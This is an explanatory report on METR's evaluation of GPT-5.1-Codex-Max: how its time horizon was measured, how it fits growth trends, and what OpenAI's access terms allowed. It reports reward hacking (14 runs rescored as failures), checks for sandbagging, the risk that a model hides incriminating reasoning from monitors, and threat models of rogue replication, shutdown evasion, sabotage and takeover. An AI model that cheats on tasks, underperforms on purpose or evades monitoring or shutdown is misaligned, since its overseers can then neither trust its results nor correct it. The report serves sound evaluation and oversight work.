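# METR's November 2025 Evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

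## What did METR set out to evaluate, and on what terms?

Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR) is a nonprofit institute in Berkeley, California, that tests how well the most capable AI models carry out long tasks on their own. Beth Barnes founded it in 2022, according to Wikipedia's *METR*. On 19 November 2025, METR published *Details about METR's Evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5.1-Codex-Max*, a report on a coding model that OpenAI released the same month. METR estimated the model's "50% time horizon" at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a confidence interval from 75 to 350 minutes, and called this an on-trend improvement over OpenAI's earlier GPT-5. It concluded that if the trend held, another six months of development at OpenAI would pose low risk from automated AI research or from AI systems escaping human control, but it could not rule out a sharp break from the trend.

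*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's main measure, the time horizon, which is the time humans typically take on tasks that a model completes with 50% success. A figure of 2 hours 42 minutes means that the model should succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person that long. The time horizon does not measure how long the model can run unattended. Vaughan (2026), in *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max*, writes of 24-hour sessions.

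Sessions of that length depend on a technique called compaction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a long coding job exceeds that limit. OpenAI trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to work across several windows by condensing the history of its work as each one fills up and continuing from the condensed version. Vaughan advises against using the model for short tasks, because compaction adds delay to work that would fit in a single window. In its system card, the safety document that accompanies a release, OpenAI described the model as focused on coding and said it would not deploy the model in any general-purpose chat application.

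### Two threat models and a six-month window

METR built the evaluation around two threat models, which are specific accounts of how AI could cause serious harm. The first is the automation of AI research, in which AI systems make AI researchers more than ten times as fast as researchers without AI assistance, or otherwise cause a rapid intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI improves AI. METR is concerned that such systems could cause or amplify a variety of risks if someone stole them or handled them carelessly. The second is rogue replication, in which an AI acquires the resources it needs to operate independently of humans, keeps them and evades shutdown.

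Both concerns stem from a larger one, AI takeover, in which AI systems disempower the world's governments and perhaps kill large numbers of people. METR acknowledged widespread disagreement about how likely this is in the foreseeable future. Because the abilities needed for a takeover seemed far off, it looked for precursor abilities that would make one significantly more plausible. METR reasoned that if models lack both precursors, the overall risk of takeover is probably low. But it noted that AI agents working inside an AI company could sabotage its activities, and so weaken later defences against takeover, without being capable of either tenfold acceleration or independent survival.

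METR left general sabotage of AI labs out of this evaluation. It had assessed the problem for GPT-5 and when reviewing Anthropic's sabotage risk report, but found it increasingly hard to decide which kinds of sabotage to cover. It thought a convincing answer might require much deeper collaboration with the developer. The only sabotage question it kept was whether the model had tampered with the evidence about itself.

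METR also did not assess the model's alignment (whether its aims match what its developers intend), its misuse by people, its persuasive abilities, the effects of its widespread use in society, or risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. METR's verdict of low risk covers only two dangers. It does not cover biology, for example, where OpenAI was treating the same model as "High" capability and released it with the safeguards it used for GPT-5.

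METR looked six months ahead because both dangers could arise before a model is released. A company can use a model for its own research long before it sells access to it, and the model could in principle escape or be stolen during that time. Evaluating only the released model would miss this period. METR therefore tried to put an upper bound on how capable a model OpenAI might build over the next six months. It checked whether GPT-5.1-Codex-Max fitted the trend of earlier models, extended that trend on aggressive assumptions, and compared the result with what each threat model would require. OpenAI addressed a narrower question in its system card, where it stated that the released model did not reach "High" capability on AI self-improvement.

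### The GPT-5 report and the meaning of "incremental"

METR had used this forward-looking approach once before, in its 7 August 2025 report on GPT-5, which evaluated GPT-5-Thinking, the version that reasons at length before it answers. METR found it very unlikely that further incremental development would produce either precursor without a dramatic break in the trend or a change in the model's architecture or affordances (the tools and permissions it can use).

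METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes two new methods used in its evaluation of GPT-5. METR had an AI system read GPT-5's reasoning, which helped METR judge that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose and exposed many cases of cheating. METR also sent OpenAI an "assurance checklist", questions whose answers made METR more confident that the results were not misleading. METR called the evaluation a big step forward, but warned that extending the approach to rapidly improving models would take considerable work.

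The forecast's weak point was that it covered only "incremental" development, which METR had defined as further improvement no greater than the step from o3, an OpenAI model it had evaluated in April 2025, to GPT-5, with no meaningful risk-relevant change in affordances or architecture. If the next model had proved dangerous because of a larger jump in capability, its development would not have counted as incremental, so the forecast would not have been wrong. METR recognised this circularity in the Codex-Max report and said that forecasts should ideally be based on inputs, such as calendar time or growth in computing power, rather than on the resulting capability gains.

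Six months is a better basis, since anyone can check the forecast once the date arrives. Some of the old problem remains, though, because METR still assumed no exceptional algorithmic breakthrough or scale-up of computing. If capability later jumps, an outsider may find it hard to tell whether the forecast itself was wrong or one of these assumptions didn't hold.

### Two weeks of access

OpenAI writes in its account of external testing that it has let outside groups test early checkpoints (versions of a model saved during development) since GPT-4. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the testing took two weeks, and the model was still changing for part of that time.

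METR received an early checkpoint on 4 November 2025. On 5 November OpenAI added access to the checkpoint's visible reasoning traces, the text a model produces as it works through a problem. This access came without "zero data retention", an arrangement in which a provider keeps no record of what a customer sends. METR sent its checklist the same day. A second checkpoint followed on 7 November, also with visible reasoning, and on 10 November OpenAI answered the most critical portions of the checklist.

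On 11 November OpenAI told METR to treat the 7 November checkpoint as final. On 12 November it warned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint's results and said METR should ideally rerun the evaluations. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary version of its report on 14 November. METR collected all the results in the published report after learning of the bug, except those it clearly attributes to an early checkpoint. This protects the findings from the bug but left METR very little time for the runs behind them.

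### What METR took on trust

Test results alone could not support METR's conclusion, because the model might have learned to hide its abilities, or OpenAI might have had tools that made it far stronger than the tests showed. METR therefore listed five assumptions that its risk assessment depended on, alongside what OpenAI had told it about each.

| What METR assumed | What OpenAI asserted, in METR's summary |
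| --- | --- |
| Training gave the model no incentive to hide relevant information or otherwise make the evaluation misleading | OpenAI had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities, and had put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning in its traces |
| The model's ability to tamper with evidence or to sandbag (deliberately underperform in a test) was no large jump over existing models | The capabilities METR measured fitted the trend in effective training compute, and there was no particular reason to think GPT-5's reasoning traces less monitorable than METR would assume |
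| METR's results agreed with what OpenAI's researchers knew | OpenAI knew of no evidence directly contradicting the core results, and had shared any techniques or internal tools known to improve performance drastically |
| The model had no unexpectedly easy opportunity to sabotage evidence gathering, safety or security at OpenAI | OpenAI did not rely on the model for critical safety or evaluation work, and did not let it perform security-critical functions without some human oversight |
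| The assumptions behind METR's 20-hour ceiling on the time horizon six months ahead were reasonable | OpenAI shared confidential information bearing on them |

METR assumed all of this was true without independently verifying it. Only OpenAI could have known most of it. The first assumption matters a lot because METR looked for signs of sandbagging by reading the model's reasoning. If training had taught the model to keep incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning traces, their absence would have been little evidence against sandbagging.

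The assertions are also worded loosely enough that a developer could satisfy them while holding back something of interest. They refer to "direct" training pressure, tools that improve performance "drastically" and "some" human oversight. One assertion concerns the reasoning traces of GPT-5, an older model than the one under test. However, METR printed only condensed versions of the assertions and had more detail than these show.

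Readers have no evidence to examine for the fifth assumption. METR allowed in its forecast for the possibility that OpenAI had similarly capable models in-house 60 days before the release, a number it picked before OpenAI had told it anything on the subject. OpenAI then supplied confidential information, and METR reported only that this made it more confident in the 20-hour ceiling.

### Who had the last word

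METR did the work under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the text before publication, so OpenAI could decide what METR published about its model. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, according to its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, but it accepts free model access and usage credits from developers, including OpenAI.

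METR defended the review as limited in purpose. It had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the reviewers would check for confidential material and intellectual property and would not judge conclusions about risk. METR did not change its conclusions, takeaways or tone as a result of the review, and made no other changes that it considered problematic. It also thought it reasonable for developers to check that an outside report does not reveal technical secrets, since that protection lets them share more. The GPT-5 case offers some support for this. Sato, a METR staff member, wrote in a comment on the forum LessWrong that METR had redacted details of the checklist, some longer extracts of reasoning, and some context about an interim report to OpenAI from the GPT-5 report. Sato wrote that none of these redactions affected the conclusions.

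An informal understanding is still a weak safeguard. OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability". METR could freely publish whatever depended only on access that had since become public. That presumably includes the model's scores on its tasks, so the agreement probably did little to distort the headline number. But METR did not have the same freedom to publish the visible reasoning and the checklist answers, which were the evidence that the scores could be trusted. A harder case would have been if METR had found something alarming in confidential material and OpenAI had objected to its publication, but this did not happen.

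By June 2026, METR was running into the limits of this kind of access. In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, METR (2026) wrote that a traditional pre-deployment evaluation could not establish whether models were merely getting better at evading OpenAI's monitoring, and that establishing this would take deep access to internal systems.

Anthropic offered something closer to this in October. It said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access". According to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, six METR researchers get company laptops, office space and roughly the internal tools that Anthropic's own risk teams use. Anthropic cannot veto publication, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR may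 say publicly whether it finds the redactions justified.

The first results show that a developer can still withhold a lot. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR freely stated its top-level conclusions about risk. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, though readers learned that it had done so.

OpenAI's arrangement, announced on 16 November 2026 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, is narrower. It covers METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's, and that it may not publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally. Sydney Von Arx, a co-author of METR's time-horizon paper who has since founded the research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI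 announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could see the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. According to OpenAI's plans, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), METR will start with misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. METR had left alignment questions of this kind out of its GPT-5.1-Codex-Max evaluation a year earlier.

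## How did METR arrive at 2 hours 42 minutes, and how firm is the figure?

METR ran GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 170 software tasks and compared its success rate on each with the time the task takes a skilled person. A curve fitted to those results crosses 50% success for a task length of 2 hours 42 minutes. The method comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025).

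### The tasks and the human times

The tasks come from three suites. The Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks (HCAST) cover cybersecurity, machine learning, software engineering and general reasoning, and take a person between one minute and 30 hours. In one 56-minute task, the agent must write a script that converts data from one format to another, inferring the rules from examples. RE-Bench contains difficult machine learning research problems, each rated at eight hours. Software Atomic Actions (SWAA) are single steps of a developer's work that take 30 seconds or less, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. METR uses them to place models from before 2023 on the same scale. METR puts the number of HCAST tasks at 90, but the total of 170 requires the original paper's count of 97, plus 7 from RE-Bench and 66 from SWAA.

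METR hired professionals with about five years' experience on average and timed them on the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, an average that gives less weight to unusually slow ones. Where METR had no usable human time, most often for the longest tasks, a researcher estimated the length. Only six of the 14 tasks of eight hours or more had human times, according to METR's (2026) announcement of a larger suite.

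Timed human attempts and researchers' estimates are both rough measures of a task's length. In a March 2026 note for METR, Alexander Barry estimated that 80% of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of three of the true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. The people METR timed were also new to the projects they worked on. When Kwa and colleagues compared contractors with the maintainers of METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix the same problems. A task of 2 hours 42 minutes is therefore one that would take a capable newcomer that long, and someone familiar with the code might finish it much sooner.

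### From attempts to a time horizon

The model works inside a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and runs its work loop. At each step, Triframe, one of METR's two main scaffolds, asks the model to propose several actions and rate them, then carries out only the highest-rated one. OpenAI's interface for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could not return several responses to one request, so METR's scaffold used more tokens (the chunks of text that a language model reads and writes) for each action. METR therefore allowed 32 million tokens per attempt, its highest budget to date. It also recalculated the score at lower budgets, counting every unfinished attempt as a failure. The gains beyond 5 million tokens were modest, so the token limit probably did not restrict the model's performance.

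METR scores every attempt as a success or a failure. For tasks with a graded score, it sets a pass mark that represents human performance. On RE-Bench, for example, the pass mark is the average score people reached in seven to nine hours. Kwa and colleagues gave each model about eight attempts per task. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR counted 385 HCAST and RE-Bench runs, or about four per task.

METR then fits a logistic curve, which falls in an S-shape from near-certain success on short tasks towards zero on long ones:

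p = σ(β(ln h − ln t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here p is the predicted probability of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and ln is the natural logarithm. The parameter β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and the function σ turns any number into a probability. If t equals h, the expression inside σ is zero and p is 50%. METR knows t for every task and fits h and β to the observed successes and failures. Some tasks belong to families of similar problems, so METR divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size to stop large families from dominating the fit.

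METR put h at 162 minutes and the 80% time horizon at about 30 minutes. Setting p to 0.8 gives β = ln 4 / ln(162/30), or about 0.82. The curve then predicts 69% success on a one-hour task, 29% on an eight-hour task and 16% on a 20-hour task. These percentages are only illustrative. METR did not report them, and they are subject to all the uncertainty in the two horizons.

A model with a predicted success rate of 50% on tasks of a given length may also succeed every time on some of them and fail every time on others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, whose horizon was slightly shorter than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's, always succeeded at about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

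### The range around the estimate

The 95% confidence interval runs from 75 to 350 minutes, a factor of a little over two on either side of the estimate. For the 80% time horizon, the interval runs from 9 to 80 minutes. METR calculates these intervals by bootstrapping. It draws a random sample of task families, then of tasks within them, then of attempts at those tasks, and fits the curve again. It repeats this thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

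Most of the interval's width comes from the choice of tasks, since two tasks that take a person equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for a model. In January, Thomas Kwa wrote for METR (2026) that he had no idea whether the true horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which METR had put at 4 hours 49 minutes, was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. At this level of precision, small differences mean very little, including the one between METR's original 162 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and the 173 minutes in its January table for the same suite.

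Comparisons between models are firmer than the individual figures, because an easy selection of tasks raises every model's score. The interval also doesn't include the uncertainty from METR's decisions about what counts as cheating, which tasks are faulty and which scaffold to use. METR tested the effects of these decisions separately, mainly to find out whether it had badly underestimated the model.

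### What changes when METR's choices change

| What METR changed | 50% time horizon |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing (the published estimate) | 2h 42m (interval 75 to 350 minutes) |
| Counted successful cheating as success | About 3h 50m |
| Removed seven faulty tasks | 3h 28m |
| Made both of these changes | About 5h 15m (interval 2 to 17.4 hours) |
| Used OpenAI's Codex scaffold | Under 1h, on a task set that did not match exactly |
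| Took the best agent's result on each task | About 10h, or 15h 35m without the faulty tasks |

The cheating was reward hacking, in which a model gets a task scored as a success without solving it. A monitor based on GPT-5 checked the 385 runs and flagged 27. METR staff reviewed those and confirmed 14, which they rescored as failures. The monitor had caught 95% of known cases from other models, so METR probably missed few. Although the 14 runs were only about 4% of the total, rescoring them cut the time horizon by about an hour and the top of its interval from 10 hours to 6. METR was right to disqualify them, since a model that cheats on a task has not shown that it can solve it.

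METR found the faulty tasks by reading failed runs from an earlier checkpoint. Some tasks relied on tools that the agent lacked, and others had ambiguous instructions. METR warned that this procedure is biased, because searching through failures finds only the faults that lowered the model's score. Removing the seven tasks raised the horizons of both GPT-5 and the newer model by about 28%, so the comparison between them barely changed. METR regarded even the combined figure of 5 hours 15 minutes as far from concerning, but the top of its interval, 17.4 hours, is close to the 20-hour ceiling that METR assumed for models six months later.

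Codex seemed to do worse than METR's usual scaffold, even though OpenAI built it for its own coding models. METR suspected that Codex suits a different way of working from the one METR's tasks require. METR also tried a simple scaffold with automatic compaction, which OpenAI had trained the model to use. This scaffold, too, seemed to do worse than the usual one, but METR had spent much less time refining it.

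In a February 2026 follow-up, METR (2026) ran GPT-5 in Codex on the larger suite. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5% of bootstrap samples, which is not a statistically significant difference. GPT-5 sometimes ended its runs in Codex by offering further help, though no user was present, which suggests that a scaffold designed for interactive use can be poorly suited to unattended tests. But GPT-5 is a general model, and METR acknowledged that a model trained for Codex might perform much better in it. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max itself, the only evidence is the imperfect comparison from November.

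METR also had to rule out saturation, which occurs when models have solved nearly every solvable task in a suite and better models can no longer score higher. It constructed a hypothetical agent that matched the best real agent on each task. This agent had a time horizon of about 10 hours, which suggests that the suite could measure horizons longer than 2 hours 42 minutes. METR noted that the 10-hour figure is too high for any real agent, because it uses the luckiest result on every task and may include cheating. Stronger evidence came in December, when Claude Opus 4.5 scored 4 hours 49 minutes on the same suite. The upper end of its confidence interval was 20 hours 25 minutes, though, so the suite was already short of hard tasks.

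METR (2026) reported in February that even the larger task suite that replaced the one used in this evaluation was nearly saturated, and in May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reported that these capabilities were also becoming harder to measure.

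### Two long projects and a search for sandbagging

METR also gave the model two software projects, which METR expected to take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours each, and graded the results by hand. One was a program that tells people when and where to stargaze, and the other was a text-based adventure game built to a specification. The final model tried each project twice, and an earlier checkpoint tried each three times. All ten attempts failed, as GPT-5's had, although one stargazing attempt got notably further than GPT-5 did.

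These failures are consistent with the time horizon but do little to confirm it. At the 16% success rate from the worked example, ten independent attempts would all fail about one time in six. Attempts at the same project are also not independent, since a model often fails a given task every time. The failures are better evidence that the estimate is not far too low, because a model that could reliably do 20-hour projects would very probably have finished at least one.

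All of these results could be misleading if the model had been sandbagging. METR used an automated monitor and human reviewers to examine 81 transcripts that included the model's visible reasoning, and found no evidence of sandbagging. It thought significant sandbagging was unlikely, partly because the scores were consistent with other benchmarks and with OpenAI's expectations. But it called its evidence weak and said "we are not as confident as we'd like to be". The sample was small, and METR had not yet analysed the reasoning across all the runs that produced its main estimate.

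### What the tasks can show

A time horizon near 2 hours 42 minutes depends heavily on a few tasks. According to *How to game the METR plot*, a December 2025 LessWrong post by the user shash42, only 14 tasks are between one and four hours long, and one or two extra successes would raise a model's horizon significantly. Most of these tasks are cybersecurity contests or machine-learning exercises, and their topics are public. An AI company could train a model on similar problems and raise its time horizon without a matching improvement elsewhere. This could happen even if the company didn't have METR in mind, since it wants its coding models to have these skills anyway.

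METR's staff conceded much of this. Kwa wrote in January that the shortage of tasks longer than two hours was becoming a problem, and that developers can train models on any task a computer can grade, which makes it hard to write gradable tasks that don't overstate real-world ability. But he argued that the long-run trend matters more than any one model's score and is much less sensitive to a few tasks.

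Barry tested part of the objection on the larger suite, where about 15% of tasks have public instructions and solutions. Leaving those out generally changed a model's 50% time horizon by 5 to 10%, but the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, mainly because the model had done so well on RE-Bench. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. The results are reassuring about leaked answers, but the test cannot detect training on similar problems, which was the post's main concern. If OpenAI's training did have that effect, 2 hours 42 minutes would overstate the model's general ability. Overestimating ability is the safer error in an assessment that tries to put an upper bound on risk.

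The figure is also weak evidence about other kinds of work. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on "messier" tasks, such as those in changing environments, than on cleaner tasks of the same length. In later work, METR found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight, partly because the models perceived the screen poorly.

A more technical objection is to the formula's assumption that difficulty for AI rises by the same amount every time the human time doubles. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 26 AI systems and the 228 tasks of the larger suite by fitting a flexible curve to the data instead of a straight line. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, and rose at a nearly steady rate elsewhere. Moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than moving from 30-minute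 to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. Their curves also predicted results on unseen tasks better than a version of METR's method.

This matters little for the estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes, which is well beyond the flat stretch, and Nguyen and Fithian found that the competing curves nearly coincide for the strongest systems. It could affect the 80% time horizon of about 30 minutes more, because that estimate is at the edge of the flat stretch, where a small change in success rate can mean a large change in task length.

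There are other reasons to distrust the 80% figure. METR fits one curve with two parameters, so the 80% horizon is not an independent measurement, and better results on hard tasks can lower it. Barry found that a few failures on very easy tasks make the whole curve too shallow, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. A fitting error that METR corrected in March 2026 also made the curves too shallow. Fitting other reasonable curves raised recent models' 80% horizons by as much as 100% and lowered their 50% horizons by up to 35%. Jonas Moss argues in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026) that the 80% figures are instead roughly ten times too long, because METR does not model how much tasks vary in difficulty. By his estimate, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 80% horizon would be closer to three minutes than thirty.

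## Did the model break from the trend of earlier models?

METR concluded that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did not break from the trend of earlier models. METR compared the model's time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes with two trends from its March 2025 time-horizon paper, one in which horizons double every seven months and one in which they double every four. The result fell between the two predictions and inside the 95% confidence interval of both. A break from the trend would have undermined METR's six-month projection.

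### Where the two trends come from

METR takes the models that set a new record when they came out, plots their time horizons against their release dates, and fits a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons. A straight line on that scale means exponential growth:

H = H₀ × 2^(d/D)

Here H₀ is the horizon at the start, d is the number of days since then, and D is the doubling time. METR does not use release dates to estimate the horizons, so the exponential growth is an observation, not a product of the method. Nguyen and Fithian criticised other parts of METR's statistics but did not challenge the exponential growth.

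The seven-month doubling time covers 2019 to early 2025, when the longest time horizon rose from about two seconds, for OpenAI's GPT-2, to about an hour, for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The four-month doubling time covers only models from 2024 onwards. It is based on fewer models and a shorter period, and in March 2025 it was unclear whether the faster pace would last. Over a year, horizons grow about 3.3-fold on the slower trend and eightfold on the faster one.

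### On trend, but barely ahead of GPT-5

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max looks like steady progress or a slowdown depending on which earlier model the trend starts from. The table extrapolates from two earlier models to 19 November 2025, using each doubling time.

| Starting point | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Measured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (56 minutes, February 2025) | About 2h 15m | About 4h 15m | 2h 42m |
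| GPT-5 (2h 17m, August 2025) | About 3h 10m | About 4h 05m | 2h 42m |

The predictions that start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon approximate METR's comparison, although METR's fitted lines do not pass exactly through that model. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max falls between these predictions, closer to the slower trend. Measured from GPT-5, it falls short of both trends. The time horizon grew about 18% in 104 days, and at that rate it would take about 14 months to double.

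GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was on trend despite being only slightly better than GPT-5, because GPT-5 had been near the upper edge of METR's forecasts. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-5, the doubling time was about 4.2 months. The small gain after GPT-5 raised the average over the full nine months to about 5.7 months, which is still between four and seven.

The small gain on the time-horizon test was probably real and not just an error in the test. METR found that its hand-graded projects, its staff's impressions and the other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared all pointed to a mild improvement over GPT-5. One would also expect a small gain from an update that came three months after a major release.

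### What a single model can show

The confidence interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 75 to 350 minutes, contains every prediction in the table. It spans about 2.2 doublings, or 9 to 16 months of progress depending on the trend. A single measurement this uncertain cannot show whether horizons are doubling every four months or every seven, so the model's fit with both trends is only weak evidence that it didn't break from them.

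The test was still useful for METR's purpose of detecting a large upward jump, because a horizon of several days would have been far above the trend. METR's highest alternative estimate for the model, which counted cheating as success and left out faulty tasks, was 5 hours 15 minutes. Even that is only about five weeks ahead of the prediction that starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and assumes a four-month doubling time.

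Critics of METR's chart object that the intervals are too wide to distinguish even models that plainly differ in ability. In METR's January 2026 table of results from the original suite, GPT-5's interval runs from 68 to 281 minutes and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's from 81 to 411, so almost all of GPT-5's interval lies within GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's. METR replies that the errors in its measurements are highly correlated across models because the models face the same tasks. The overlap therefore exaggerates the doubt about which model is better.

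METR is right about this, but the 18% difference is still imprecise despite the correlation, because models have different strengths and chance affects each run. The January table lists GPT-5 at 138 minutes and the newer model at 173. That 25% gain would mean a doubling time of between ten and eleven months instead of 14, and an 11-minute adjustment to one model was enough to cause the change. The evidence that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max improved on GPT-5 is fairly good, but we can learn very little about the pace of progress from these two models.

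### Reactions in November 2025

Many readers compared the result with *AI 2027*, a scenario published by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in April 2025 in which AI systems take over AI research and far surpass humans within a few years. The scenario has AI time horizons growing faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the one before.

The AI researcher Samuel Albanie posted the new result as a data point for the graph in the *AI 2027* scenario. It was above the ordinary exponential line but well below the scenario's curve. Kokotajlo agreed that things seemed to be going somewhat slower than in the scenario, and gave a personal timeline of "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". Kokotajlo added that the group's timelines were already longer than 2027 when it published the scenario.

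Others paid more attention to OpenAI's own tests. Miles Brundage and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who both work on AI policy, highlighted one made up of problems that had each delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day. GPT-5 had solved 2% of them and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved 8%. Ó hÉigeartaigh called the jump very notable and took it as a sign of more to come. The result shows that a small gain in time horizon can accompany a larger relative gain on harder research work. However, the security firm Irregular found the model's offensive cyber skills similar to GPT-5's or slightly weaker.

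The comparison with *AI 2027* soon needed revising. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November, five days after OpenAI's model, and on 19 December METR published a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for it. That is slightly above what a four-month doubling time from Claude 3.7 Sonnet would predict, whereas OpenAI's model was near the slower trend.

The gap between these two models is uncertain. Claude Opus 4.5's 80% time horizon was only 27 minutes, against 32 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in METR's updated figures, so someone who cared about reliable success would have seen no progress. Claude Opus 4.5 did unusually well on long tasks compared with its results on shorter ones, which flattened its success curve and lengthened its 50% time horizon.

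### The same models on a larger suite

In January 2026, METR replaced its original suite, Time Horizon 1.0, with Time Horizon 1.1. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, for a total of 228. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, although only five of the 31 had human completion times. METR also changed the software that runs the tests, which had little effect on the scores.

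On the new suite, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes. METR added GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 3 February with a horizon of 237 minutes, 37% above its earlier score. Because GPT-5 had gained more, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's lead over it shrank to 11%. That lead alone would imply a doubling time of almost two years.

Against the longer trend, however, the model now looked better. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's estimate had risen only from 56 to 60 minutes, so the doubling time between that model and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max fell from 5.7 months to about 4.4. The change in tasks alone moved GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from closer to the seven-month trend to closer to the four-month one.

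The fitted trends changed too:

| Period covered | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.0 | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days, using old scores for the earliest models |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (interval 129 to 211) | 131 days (interval 107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Growth since 2023 appeared faster because the new suite lowered the scores of older models and raised those of recent ones. The scores of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%. METR thought the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty and so reflected a slightly different trend. It considered the new suite better overall, but the drop in doubling time from 165 to 131 days is not evidence that progress sped up between the two estimates.

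The fitting error that had made METR's curves too shallow also exaggerated the growth in time horizons. METR's code penalized steep curves too strongly, through a technique called regularization. Most tasks are well within a strong model's reach, and a shallower curve fitted to those successes falls to 50% at a longer task length, which inflates the horizon. For weak models, the error tended to lower the horizon. METR corrected it on 3 March 2026, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

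In its note on the correction, METR plots a new curve for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max but does not state the corrected horizon. A cut of at most 20% would leave it between about 3 hours 10 minutes and 3 hours 57 minutes. At a four-month doubling time, the maximum cut equals less than six weeks of progress, so the correction affects the model's exact score much more than it affects the trend.

### Which trend was it?

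Later models followed the faster trend. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a time horizon of about 12 hours after METR's March correction. In November, Kinniment and colleagues estimated that time horizons were doubling about every 110 days, close to the 109 days that METR had calculated for models since 2024 on the original suite. Their estimate is not strictly comparable with the earlier ones because they used new and harder tasks.

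GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was therefore a modest release during a period of fast growth. It was a little under three months behind the four-month doubling trend projected from Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the original suite, and about one month behind on the larger suite, before the March correction. METR's finding that the model had not jumped ahead of the trend is still well supported. The seven-month doubling trend, which the model's result had seemed to support in November 2025, predicted the following year's growth poorly.

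There is less support for the idea that growth keeps accelerating, as it does in *AI 2027*. METR compared several curves on data up to March 2025 and found that an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbolic curve, whose growth rate keeps rising. Since then the doubling time has been well below seven months, but 110 days is no shorter than METR's earlier estimates for the period since 2024. A single change to a faster, fairly steady pace would explain these numbers about as well as continued acceleration.

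The doubling time is also more certain than any one model's time horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data while allowing for uncertainty in the human times, including failed attempts and tasks that no human had completed. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Individual horizons could change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times had a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount doesn't affect the doubling time. The doubling time would change if METR had given its harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler could not check without more data.

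The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes is another reason to doubt the faster trend. The record-setting models of 2024 passed through much of that range, so some of the rapid growth in their time horizons may have required little growth in ability. But when Nguyen and Fithian estimated ability directly and rescaled it, their results almost matched METR's original chart. So the chart seems to track ability well, even where its conversion of ability into human time is doubtful.

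A year after Kokotajlo's remark, the comparison with *AI 2027* had reversed, with Mowshowitz (2026) putting progress several months ahead of the scenario. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* cites METR's finding that AI research at Anthropic was moving about twice as fast. That finding concerns research speed rather than time horizons, so it does not show that the November 2025 reading of the graph was mistaken at the time.

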